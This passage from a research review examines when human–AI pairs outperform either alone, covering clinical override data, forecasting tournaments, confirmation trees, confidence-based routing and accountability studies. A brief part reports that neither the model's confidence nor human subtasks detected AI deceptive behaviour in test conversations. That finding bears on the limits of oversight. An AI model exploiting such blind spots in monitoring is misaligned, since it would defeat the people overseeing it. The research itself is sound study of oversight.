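The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. The average g was then +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it (Bayes factor 21). Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback lets people learn which explanations to believe.

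The Bayes factor of 21, which would usually count as strong evidence, relies on only 24 effect sizes from at most ten papers. The estimate of +0.30 is also uncertain, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. No study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have used tasks that were easier to learn. Feedback remained associated with better results when Berger and colleagues tried to account for such differences by adding other study features to their model one at a time, but this cannot rule out unrecorded differences.

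Feedback can teach people that an AI is more accurate than they are. If they then follow it every time, the pair will no longer do worse than the AI alone, but it will not do better either. To do better, people have to learn which of the AI's answers are wrong.

### When does overriding the AI pay off?

The conditions that Campagner and colleagues derived show how well people must distinguish the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a pair keeps every answer on which its members agree. It can then differ from the AI only when it sides with the human. If the human is right, the pair gains a correct answer that the AI would have missed, and if the human is wrong, it loses one that the AI had. Therefore:

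pair's accuracy − AI's accuracy = share of cases where it rightly sides with the human − share where it wrongly does

The comparison with the human works the same way:

pair's accuracy − human's accuracy = share of cases where it rightly sides with the AI − share where it wrongly does

Complementarity requires the pair to be more accurate than either partner alone. To beat the AI, the pair must be right more often than not when it sides with the human against the AI, and to beat the human, it must be right more often than not when it sides with the AI against the human. If the AI is the more accurate partner, only the first condition needs checking, because a pair that beats the AI also beats the human.

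Suppose a human is right on 70 of 100 yes/no questions and an AI on 80. Both are right on 58 and both are wrong on 8. They disagree on the other 34, where the human is right on 12 and the AI on 22. The table shows two ways of settling these disagreements.

| | Both conditions met | First condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sides with the human, who is right | 9 | 5 |
| Sides with the human, who is wrong | 5 | 9 |
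| Sides with the AI, which is right | 17 | 13 |
| Sides with the AI, which is wrong | 3 | 7 |
| Pair's accuracy | 84% | 76% |

The pair uses the human's answer 14 times in each column. In the first, the human keeps 9 of 12 right answers but only 5 of 22 wrong ones. In the second, the human keeps about 41% of both the right and the wrong answers, which is no better than choosing at random. The second pair is six points more accurate than the human alone but four points less accurate than the AI.

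To beat the AI here, the human must keep their right answers at more than 22/12, or about 1.8, times the rate at which they keep their wrong ones. In general, the ratio of these two rates must exceed the share of cases where only the AI is right (the risk) divided by the share where only the human is right (the opportunity).

The seven clinical datasets that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed can be broken down in the same way. In each, clinicians answered first, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision.

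| Task | AI's lead over clinicians | Right answers kept when the AI was wrong | Wrong answers kept when the AI was right | Pair compared with better partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee lesions on MRI | 3.9 points | 91% | 84% | −3.0 points |
| Heartbeat patterns | 10.7 points | 86% | 59% | −3.6 points |
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy | 10.5 points | 85% | 63% | −5.6 points |
| Small-bowel lesions | 3.1 points | 85% | 66% | −0.5 points |
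| Spinal fractures | −1.0 points | 90% | 19% | +9.4 points |
| Ulcerative colitis | −2.7 points | 78% | 66% | +1.6 points |
| Colorectal lesions | −3.9 points | 64% | 23% | +3.4 points |

Human–AI pairs failed to beat the better partner alone only in the four datasets where the AI was ahead. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and argue that when an AI has a large advantage, people rely on it too much and stop correcting its mistakes.

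The figures confirm the pattern but suggest a different cause. Where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, they still kept about 85% or more of their right answers when it disagreed, so they had not stopped correcting it. But they also kept most of their wrong answers. With colorectal lesions, clinicians gave up over a third of their right answers but still scored higher than either partner alone, partly because they also gave up 77% of their wrong ones.

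When the AI is more accurate, the human is wrong in most disagreements, so being equally stubborn about right and wrong answers reduces accuracy more. Clinicians may still become less vigilant after months with a very good AI, but these datasets do not show it. If stubbornness is the main problem, urging clinicians to trust themselves more could reduce accuracy further.

### Does conversation help?

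In those datasets, the AI gave clinicians a finished answer, whereas a conversation lets people ask for reasons, supply missing facts and notice contradictions. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions alone and then in conversation with GPT-4o or a small Llama model. Alone, people answered 55.5% of questions correctly, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. People working with GPT-4o did better than people or GPT-4o alone, and people working with Llama also improved. The gains extended to questions that the AI could not solve alone.

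In one experiment, 1,621 people received fixed AI advice with explanations. On average, the human–AI pairs outperformed both the people and the AI working alone, but they did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong. The pairs achieved only 21–38% of the gain available to someone who always chose the right answer when either partner had it.

It is less certain that conversation with GPT-4o produced complementarity in ChatBench, an experiment by Chang and colleagues (2025). Kong and colleagues also analysed that experiment and found that GPT-4o alone was more accurate than workers who had its help. The two analyses used different selections of answers. A model's score can also depend on whether it reasons before answering, so once someone started a conversation, GPT-4o may have been able to answer some questions that had seemed too hard for it.

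### Forecasting with people and AI

Forecasting allows a cleaner comparison because a model cannot have memorised answers that nobody knows yet. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of ten leading bots. For yes/no questions, a team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. A negative score means the bots did worse than the professionals.

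The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals' summer lead of 0.26 points per question is a statistical tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result against superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, but the institute last collected their forecasts in 2024 and has to extrapolate their current performance. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some ForecastBench questions supposedly about real-world events, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, depend on standard databases. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome,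 but the objection matters if AI is especially good at looking up data.

Even if professionals and bots are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts can reduce the squared error where they disagree. In the spring tournament, they clearly disagreed on some questions. The professionals did better on 64% of those questions, but the bots' wins were often by larger margins.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report from Bridgewater AIA Labs, compares an AI system with the consensus on active prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The AI was less accurate than the consensus, but combining the two produced better forecasts than the consensus alone. Because the AI was the weaker partner, this result does not show that weaker human forecasters can improve a stronger AI.

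Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, tested that harder case in a small pilot. The participants, students and other adults, forecast questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Of these participants, 42 used a language model and 35 did not. Each forecast's score was its squared error times 100, so lower scores are better and always answering 50% would score 25. People without AI averaged 14.7, while the models alone averaged 5.5.

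| How people used the model | Number of people | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly adopted its answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used it to check a prior guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 3.8 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 13.6, far worse than the models alone. The nine who reasoned back and forth did better on average than even the best model, which scored 4.6. But Ming sorted participants into these groups afterwards, and the nine's lead over the models' average could be due to chance. Participants worked in teams of three, so the nine results are not independent. Ming describes the findings as preliminary and plans a larger study.

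### Does stronger AI make the human redundant?

A person can correct an AI only when it is wrong, so the possible gain shrinks and becomes harder to achieve as the AI improves. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time on yes/no questions, with errors independent of the AI's. The last column shows how many times as often the person must keep a right answer as a wrong one, when the AI disagrees, to match the AI's accuracy.

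| AI's accuracy | Only the human right | Only the AI right | Ratio needed to match the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16.0% | 16.0% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 8.0% | 18.0% | 2.3 |
| 95% | 4.0% | 19.0% | 4.8 |
| 99% | 0.8% | 19.8% | 24.8 |

The orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures were the most selective of the seven clinical groups, with a ratio of 4.7. The four groups that worked with a more accurate AI had ratios between 1.1 and 1.5. When the AI is 99% accurate, even someone who accepted all its right answers and rejected all its wrong ones would add only 0.8 points. If human and AI errors are positively correlated, as they usually are, the possible gain is even smaller. These figures are consistent with the models described earlier, in which an AI does better alone once it is capable enough.

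People can still improve accuracy if they know something the AI does not. Campagner and colleagues use the psychologist Paul Meehl's term "broken leg" for cases where a person correctly spots an algorithm's error. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema, but an observer who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction.

Such knowledge helps only if people use it selectively. Suppose that in two cases out of 100, a physician has a decisive fact that the AI lacks, and the AI is wrong in one of them. Correcting that error adds one right answer. If the physician also overrides the AI in five ordinary cases, three of which the AI had right, the pair gains two right answers and loses three. That net loss of one cancels the benefit of the private information. The physician could also give the AI the missing fact, and would then be valuable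 as a source of information even if the AI had better judgement.

Another reason to keep a person involved is that an AI may be unreliable on cases unlike those it learned from, and a person may notice the difference. *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a review of research on combined forecasts, argues that human judgement remains critical when data are sparse or the situation is complex and uncertain. But people can struggle in unfamiliar conditions too. *Confirmation bias* describes a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which pairs did not outperform the AI alone on cases unlike its training data. That study used older AI, but it shows that people do not automatically have an advantage when conditions change.

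A better reason to include a person may be to prevent rare but very harmful errors, which average accuracy counts the same as minor ones. Vaccaro and colleagues point out in their 2024 analysis that preventing a few such errors may justify including a person even if the AI is more accurate on average. Suppose that in 1,000 cases an AI makes 20 errors that each cause 1 unit of harm and one that causes 100, for a total of 120. If adding a person doubles the minor errors to 40 but halves the chance of the major one, the expected harm falls to 90.

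Most experiments can't show whether people catch rare, serious AI errors. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 cases, someone who judges 30 cases has about a 3% chance of encountering it. The students in Skitka's study also missed many events that their aid failed to announce, so we can't assume that people will notice a rare failure just because they are responsible for watching. A hospital that keeps physicians involved to catch these errors could plant some among realistic test cases, then count how many the physicians catch and how many correct answers they overturn.

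## Which ways of combining human and AI judgement work best?

In most of the experiments described so far, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. The same person and AI can do better or worse under a different procedure. Procedures differ in whether the person and the AI first answer independently, what settles a disagreement, and how much human time they take.

| Procedure | Are the first answers independent? | What settles a disagreement | Human work |
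|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the AI's advice | Only if the person answers first | The same person's judgement | One person on every case |
| Statistical merging | Yes | Both sides' confidence and past record | One person on every case |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | Yes | A second person | One person on every case, and a second on disagreements |
| Routing by AI confidence | Yes | The AI's confidence | Only the cases the AI passes on |

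None of these methods is best in every setting. If the AI may decide some cases alone, routing takes the least human time. Its gains over the AI alone have ranged from nothing to almost four percentage points. If a person must support every answer, asking a second person to settle disagreements has usually worked better than showing the first person the AI's advice.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

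Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose a procedure for yes/no questions that needs no record of past cases:

1. A human and an AI answer the question separately.
2. If their answers match, that answer is final.
3. If their answers differ, a second human answers, and that answer is final.

This amounts to a majority vote among two humans and an AI, in which the second human votes only if the first human and the AI disagree.

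Let h be the accuracy of each human and a the accuracy of the AI, and suppose that all three make errors independently. The final answer is right in three situations:

- The first human and the AI are both right, with probability ha.
- The first human is right, the AI is wrong and the second human is right, with probability h(1 − a)h.
- The first human is wrong, the AI is right and the second human is right, with probability (1 − h)ah.

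Adding these gives:

accuracy = h² + 2h(1 − h)a

The second human answers only when the first human and the AI differ, so:

human answers per case = 1 + h(1 − a) + (1 − h)a

If the humans are right 80% of the time and the AI 85%, the tree is right 91.2% of the time and uses 1.29 human answers per case. A majority vote among three such humans is right 89.6% of the time and uses 2.32 answers per case, even if the third votes only when the first two disagree.

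The tree's answer differs from the AI's only when both humans disagree with the AI. In the example, both humans are right and the AI is wrong in 9.6% of cases, while the reverse happens in 3.4%. The tree therefore beats the AI by 6.2 points. In general, it beats the AI if:

a < h² / (h² + (1 − h)²)

The right-hand side is the chance that two humans who agree are right. It is 94% if each is right 80% of the time, and 84% if each is right 70% of the time.

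Most of this advantage disappears if the two humans make similar mistakes. Suppose their errors correlate at 0.5 but remain independent of the AI's. Both are then right in 72% of cases and both wrong in 12%, so the tree's accuracy falls to 85.6%, barely above the AI's 85%.

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets by combining the stored answers of pairs of people with those of an AI. In all six, the tree was more accurate than a majority vote among three people. The gain was 10.4 percentage points on skin images taken with a dermatoscope and on questions from a geopolitical forecasting competition. It was 8.5 points on other skin photographs, 7.9 on deepfake videos, 4.5 on ForecastBench questions and 2.3 on predicting whether defendants would be rearrested. The tree also needed fewer human answers than the vote, with savings ranging from 28% in the forecasting competition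 to 44% for the rearrest predictions.

However, the AI alone was more accurate than the tree in all six datasets. In five of them, people's answers were more similar to each other than to the AI's, the pattern that erodes the tree's advantage in the example above. The tests therefore support replacing some experts on a panel with an AI, but they give no reason to add people to an AI that could decide alone.

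An organisation can also make the tree favour one kind of mistake by changing how readily the AI flags a case. If the AI flags every skin image as possible cancer, the tree clears an image only when both humans do, and if the AI flags none, the tree reports cancer only when both humans do.

### A second person or AI advice?

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with showing people the AI's advice, using ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements. The tree takes between 1.2 and 1.5 people per case on average, while advice always takes one.

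| Task | Tree's lead over advice, in points | 95% interval | People per case in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 6.7 | 3.0 to 10.3 | 1.49 |
| Rearrest | 5.8 | 4.6 to 7.1 | 1.38 |
| Skin cancer, 24 images | 4.7 | −3.3 to 12.1 | 1.35 |
| Deepfake videos | 4.6 | 1.1 to 7.8 | 1.42 |
| Skin cancer, 196 images | 3.3 | 1.0 to 5.7 | 1.33 |
| News headlines | 3.0 | −4.2 to 9.9 | 1.48 |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 2.2 | 0.9 to 3.5 | 1.20 |
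| Tone of book reviews | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 | 1.22 |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 1.1 | −0.1 to 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Tone of beer reviews | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.3 | 1.30 |

The tree was 4.45 points more accurate across all cases, but more than half of those cases were rearrest predictions, on which it had a large lead. The simple average of the ten differences is 3.4 points.

The tree did better because people who saw the AI's advice usually kept their own answers. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they switched to its answer 34% of the time, while a second person who had not seen the AI's answer agreed with it 71% of the time. But when the AI disagreed and was wrong, people who saw its advice kept their right answer 80% of the time, while the second person was right 47% of the time.

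The AI disagreed with the first person and was right in about 21% of all cases, and it disagreed and was wrong in 13%. People with advice settled about 52% of these disagreements correctly, and the second person settled about 62%. On average, the second person did no better than a rule of always following the AI, which would also have settled about 62% correctly.

If errors are independent, the second person in the tree is as accurate on disagreements as on cases in general. Advice works better than the tree if the person who receives it settles disagreements correctly more often than that second person would. This can happen when people are good at recognising wrong advice, or when they are so poor at the task that they should nearly always follow the AI, as with the fake hotel reviews. People alone were right about 51% of those reviews, hardly better than guessing, while the AI was right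 about 87%. When people saw the AI's answer and a statement of its accuracy, they were 6.0 percentage points more accurate than the tree.

The hotel reviews were the only task on which the tree did worse than advice with explanations or other added information. Berger and colleagues made 16 such comparisons, and the tree was more accurate in 11. Three of those 11 results are weak evidence, because the comparison groups saw highlighted words or similar examples but never the AI's answer.

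The tree's accuracy also depends on the second person, who settles the disagreements. Berger and colleagues ranked people by their unaided accuracy in the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice. When the second person came from the top third, the tree was more accurate than advice by 17 points if the first person was in the bottom third, and by 5.6 points if the first person was in the top third. When the second person came from the bottom third, the tree did slightly worse than advice, whichever third the first person was in. A clinic could therefore ask junior staff to read every scan and senior staff to read only the disputed ones.

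These results come from recombining stored answers, so no team actually worked this way in the tests. In a clinic, the second reader would know that every case they received was disputed, which could change their judgement. The tree also used up to 0.5 more people per case on average, so a comparison with two people who both saw the advice might have narrowed the gap.

### How routing by confidence works

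To set up routing by confidence, a developer collects cases with known answers and records the AI's confidence in each of its answers. The developer then calibrates these scores. A common method is isotonic regression, which fits a curve that maps stated confidence to actual accuracy and never slopes downwards. If the AI was right on 70% of the answers it gave with 90% confidence, the curve turns a score of 90% into 70%.

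The developer then tries many thresholds. For each one, the AI decides the cases above it and people decide the rest. The developer keeps the threshold with the highest combined accuracy. The final test needs new cases, because the cases used to choose a threshold will make it look better than it is.

Calibration corrects the AI's confidence scores but does not change their order. If the AI was more confident in a wrong answer than in a right one, the wrong answer's calibrated score will still be at least as high. Li and Steyvers (2025) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that calibrating a model after training is therefore easy, while teaching it to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong usually requires changing the model or its training.

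A less accurate AI can be the better partner if its confidence is more informative. Suppose a person is right on 70% of cases, regardless of the AI's confidence. One AI is right on 75% of cases and always reports 75% confidence, so using its confidence to decide which cases to hand to the person cannot raise accuracy above 75%. A second AI is right on 70% of cases. It reports 90% confidence on half of all cases and 50% on the other half, and it is right at those rates. If the person decides the cases where it reports 50%, the pair is right on 80% of all cases.

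Li and Steyvers show that the best threshold is the point where the AI and the person are equally likely to be right, which is 70% in this example. In their experiment, 110 people with help from an AI judged which colour of dot was most common in an animation. People made better decisions when the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly.

### Routing in fact-checking

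Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested routing on 1,918 sentences from answers Google's Gemini model had given users. An AI searched the web for evidence on each sentence and judged whether the sentence was accurate. The researchers ran the AI 50 times per sentence, took its most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence.

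The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences. Online raters were right 75.1% of the time individually, and 80.6% when several raters voted on each sentence. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters' vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the raters' vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Each vote takes about 5.5 ratings, so collecting votes only for the low-confidence sentences would take an average of roughly 0.8 human ratings per sentence across the whole set.

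Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help the raters with the sentences it was unsure about. They compared nine kinds of assistance with no assistance, using different raters for each. Accuracy on the 280 sentences improved significantly only when raters saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict. Individual accuracy then rose from 69.3% to 73.3%.

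When the AI was right, raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. But when the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than unassisted raters, so their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Raters who saw only the evidence were right 79.3% of the time when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, about the same as unassisted raters (61.5%). The quoted evidence may have been useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

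In a further round, more raters saw the evidence when judging each sentence. Using their majority vote for the 280 sentences brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, significantly better than routing to unassisted raters.

Some of this last gain may reflect practice, because many raters had taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, unassisted raters were individually right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%, and routing to them gave 90.3% accuracy overall. By then, showing the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which would exaggerate the gain. Routing still beat the AI over a range of thresholds, so that choice is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

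### The follow-up on more varied tasks

One of the same researchers led a follow-up on a wider range of tasks, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). It used 1,886 questions that tested expert knowledge, factual recall, understanding of long texts and detection of deception. More than 420 online participants and the language model GPT-5-mini answered them. The researchers left out one set of factual questions because the model got 98.3% of them right. They used 40% of the remaining questions to calibrate confidence and choose thresholds, then tested on the other 952.

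The people's majority vote was right 49.9% of the time and the model 68.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, a gain of about four questions out of 952, which could easily be due to chance. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so perfect routing would have gained 8.9 points. The rules could not identify those questions because the model was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception tasks, its confidence predicted whether it was right no better than chance. Routing did similarly badly on other safety-relevant tasks, as described earlier.

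An AI's low confidence is a reason to ask a person only if the person is likely to do better. In the fact-checking study, people were more accurate than the AI on the sentences it was unsure about. In the follow-up, the participants' vote was right only 28.4% of the time on the questions where the AI was least confident, compared with 37.7% for the AI. The participants were not experts, and questions that were hard for the AI were often hard for them too.

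Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on these questions, similar to those Shi and colleagues tested. When people saw the model's two most likely answers, their accuracy rose to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. People also tended to choose the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

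When people instead worked on subtasks, accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts, but they got none of the deception questions right. People can't correct an error if no subtask covers the relevant question, and here the model had created subtasks about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, but none about whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

### Designing a procedure from one measured curve

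There are too many ways to combine automation and advice for a developer to test them all. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; latest version August 2026) instead proposes measuring one curve and calculating the best design from it.

The curve, V(x), is how often people are right when they see a calibrated AI probability x that a statement is true. If they simply followed the AI, they would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Someone who follows an AI that gives a 10% chance of truth, for example, will call the statement false and be right 90% of the time. The design then follows in two steps:

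1. Automate the cases where following the AI is more accurate than V(x), and pass the rest to people.
2. Use the shape of the curve to decide how much of the AI's information people should see.

For the second step, suppose the AI gives half of a group of statements a 40% chance of being true and the other half 60%. The designer can show people these figures or only the group's average, 50%. Showing the average is better only if people who see 50% are more accurate than the average of those who see 40% and those who see 60%, which could happen if seeing 50% made people check more carefully. If V is convex, meaning it curves upwards like a bowl, showing the exact figures is always at least as good.

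In the first stage of the fact-checking experiment, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia after seeing GPT-4o's probability that each was true. The curve of people's accuracy against the AI's probability was roughly convex. When the AI gave a 50% chance, people were right 62% of the time, so they added information the AI lacked. When the AI was confident, they would have done better by following it. The optimal design was therefore to automate cases where the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, and to give people the rest along with the exact probability.

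In the second stage, the researchers tested this design and four others on new participants. The time column counts automated statements as zero.

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases, show the AI's probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 |
| Automate confident cases, hide the AI's probability on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 |
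| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 |

The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time. Automating the confident cases improved accuracy and more than halved the human time compared with having people decide everything. Showing people the AI's probability on the remaining cases added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that a statistical rule merging people's stated probabilities with the AI's could reach 75.3%, which is little better than the best design in the table.

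How much people contribute may depend on the AI's limits at the time. GPT-4o had no internet access, while participants could search the web. Agarwal and colleagues used the same curve to estimate how the optimal design would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. They estimated that it would pass a much smaller but still substantial share of statements to people, and would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

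The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. This assumption can fail when people's information is correlated with the AI's. In the extreme case, the person and the AI have exactly the same information. If the AI gives a statement 50% because that information doesn't favour either answer, the person can only guess and is right half the time. But suppose the designer mixes equal numbers of statements to which the AI gives 0% and 100%, and shows people only "50%". The person has the information to answer all of these correctly, and is always right. People see 50% in both situations, so no single value of V(0.5) can describe their accuracy in both.

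In the experiment, people's estimates were weakly correlated with the AI's, at 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. The curve's clearest error was for people working without the AI, who were 1.6 points more accurate than it predicted. Statements the AI was confident about were probably also somewhat easier for people. The correlation could be much stronger when a physician and an AI read the same scan, so a hospital should test a design calculated this way before relying on it.

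### Training an AI for what it adds

The procedures so far take the AI as given, but a developer can also train it to be right where people are wrong. Suppose a person gets 70 of 100 cases right, and a router sends the AI exactly the other 30. One AI would get 80 of the 100 cases right alone, but only 15 of those 30, so the pair gets 85 right. A second AI is less accurate alone, with 70 right, but it gets 25 of those 30 right, so the pair gets 95.

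AI models are usually trained to be accurate on their own. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, instead trained for the accuracy of the human and machine together. The model focuses on learning the cases that people find hard, and the system learns to ask for human input on cases that the model finds hard. In tests on a scientific discovery task and a medical diagnosis task, the combined systems outperformed both people and machines alone.

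*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains in its summary of this work that joint training matters most for simpler models. A simple model will make some errors however it is trained, so it helps if they are errors a person can correct. A model that makes few errors benefits less from joint training.

Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) later extended the idea from classification to choices between courses of action in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*. They trained a model to choose well where people choose badly, and a router that assigns each case to a person or the model. In tests on real human responses and partly simulated data, the combination did better than either people or the model alone.

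An AI trained this way may be a poor adviser if people see all its answers. The second AI in the example is wrong on 25 cases that the person finds easy. Someone who notices those mistakes may start to ignore its advice on the hard cases, where it would help most. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) proposes adaptive ensembles that agree with the person in some situations and complement them in others.

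Training an AI to complement people also requires a record of how they answer, which can go out of date. The fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study improved by more than seven points between the first and last rounds. An AI trained to compensate for their early mistakes might have used much of its capacity on errors they no longer made.

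## What does it add that a human must answer for the result?

People give two reasons for making a human answer for a decision that an AI helped make. One is that the human will take more care, so the decision will be more accurate. The other is that someone should answer for the decision even if accuracy doesn't improve. A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis may want an explanation and compensation, and the hospital needs to know whose practice has to change.

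Making a human answer for decisions may make them more accurate, and an institution may also owe it to the people it affects. Experiments can test only the first reason. If an AI is more accurate alone than with a human, accuracy is a reason to remove the human, but a patient, for example, still needs someone to complain to.

### Why an AI cannot yet answer for a result

Scientific journals have had to decide whether a human must answer for AI-produced work because researchers began to list chatbots as authors. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires every author to be accountable for all aspects of the work and to make sure that any question about its accuracy or integrity is investigated and resolved. The committee says chatbots should not be authors because they cannot take this responsibility, so the human authors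 answer for everything they submit, including any part that an AI produced. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journal editors, adds that an AI tool is not a legal entity and so cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement.

These rules apply even if AI does good science. A model may be able to explain an analysis better than the people who submitted it. A university can dismiss a researcher who invents data and a court can order a physician to pay damages, but a model has no job, licence or money to lose, and its developer may have withdrawn it by the time anyone asks about the result. A model could have something to lose if the law gave AI systems property and duties of their own.

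Computer-checked proofs show that a person can be accountable for a result without making it more accurate. Once the proof checker Lean has accepted a proof, a mathematician's accountability doesn't make it any more valid, but the mathematician still answers for the claim that the formal statement matches the theorem they announced.

Someone other than the person who used the AI can answer for the result. A patient can sue a hospital or a manufacturer, and both can pay more than a single physician could. Accountability is therefore a weaker reason to have a human review every decision.

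### When accountability improves judgement

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on how people think when they expect to have to justify themselves. It concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thinking mainly when people learn of it before they form an opinion and do not know what their audience believes. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask and wants to know how people reached their judgement. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

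An earlier experiment shows why these conditions matter. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their opinions on affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear freeze and the death penalty. Some expected their answers to stay anonymous. Others expected to justify them to another participant, whom the researchers described as liberal, described as conservative or did not describe. Half wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, and half afterwards.

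People who knew the other participant's views moved their own towards them. Those who did not know, and had not yet taken a position, thought in more complex ways and considered objections. Those who had already taken a position put their effort into defending it. The experiment measured how people reasoned about political questions, which have no agreed correct answers, so it does not show that the more complex thinkers were right more often.

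Both of the unhelpful reactions could occur with AI. If physicians know that their managers are enthusiastic about a new diagnostic system, agreeing with it is an easy way to win their approval. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising managers, found that accountability can lead people to emphasise information that suits those they answer to, even when other information is more accurate.

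People who answer before seeing the AI's answer form their first judgement independently, but they may then defend it. A physician who has signed a diagnosis, for example, may feel obliged to stand by it. A hospital might reduce this problem by treating the first answer as a private note and holding the physician accountable only for the final one. None of these studies has tested that arrangement.

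The advice to judge people on how they reach a decision, rather than on how it turns out, has an important exception. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) ran a ten-month forecasting tournament with 1,850 people. They randomly assigned forecasters to one of three kinds of accountability: scores for the accuracy of their forecasts, for the quality of their reasoning and research, or for both. The table gives the squared error of each group's average forecast, on a scale where always answering 50% to yes/no questions scores 0.50.

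| What the scores rewarded | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 |
| Accuracy and process | 0.30 |
| Process | 0.33 |

The advantage of rewarding accuracy grew over time. Chang and colleagues suggest that people who answer only for results are freer to experiment and learn what works. But forecasters who answered for their process wrote explanations that helped others more. A group with no accountability did much worse, at 0.41, but the researchers warn that its members were not well matched with the accountable forecasters.

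Forecasters in the tournament saw about three of their questions resolve each month, so they could learn from results. A physician may never find out whether a diagnosis was right, and even a good decision can turn out badly. Judging the process makes more sense in such cases, but Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen suggest that it may improve performance only on tasks where people have to weigh and combine all the information. If so, it would help a reviewer less when the job is to notice one decisive fact that the AI missed.

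Both kinds of accountability also give people an incentive to improve their scores without improving their work. Tetlock and Mellers point out in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* that analysts can raise their accuracy scores by taking on easier questions. If the organisation scores their process instead, analysts may spend their time trying to look rigorous.

### Accountability in experiments with automation

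Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, tested whether accountability reduces the errors students make when they rely on an automated aid in a simulated cockpit. They told different groups of students to expect to justify different parts of their performance. Students who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions checked the aid more often, missed fewer events that it had failed to announce and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. Having to justify other parts of the task, such as response speed, did not help in the same way. Accountability therefore seems to direct effort to whatever people expect to justify.

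The result did not hold for professional pilots. In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots they were accountable had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes the same pattern among students and pilots.

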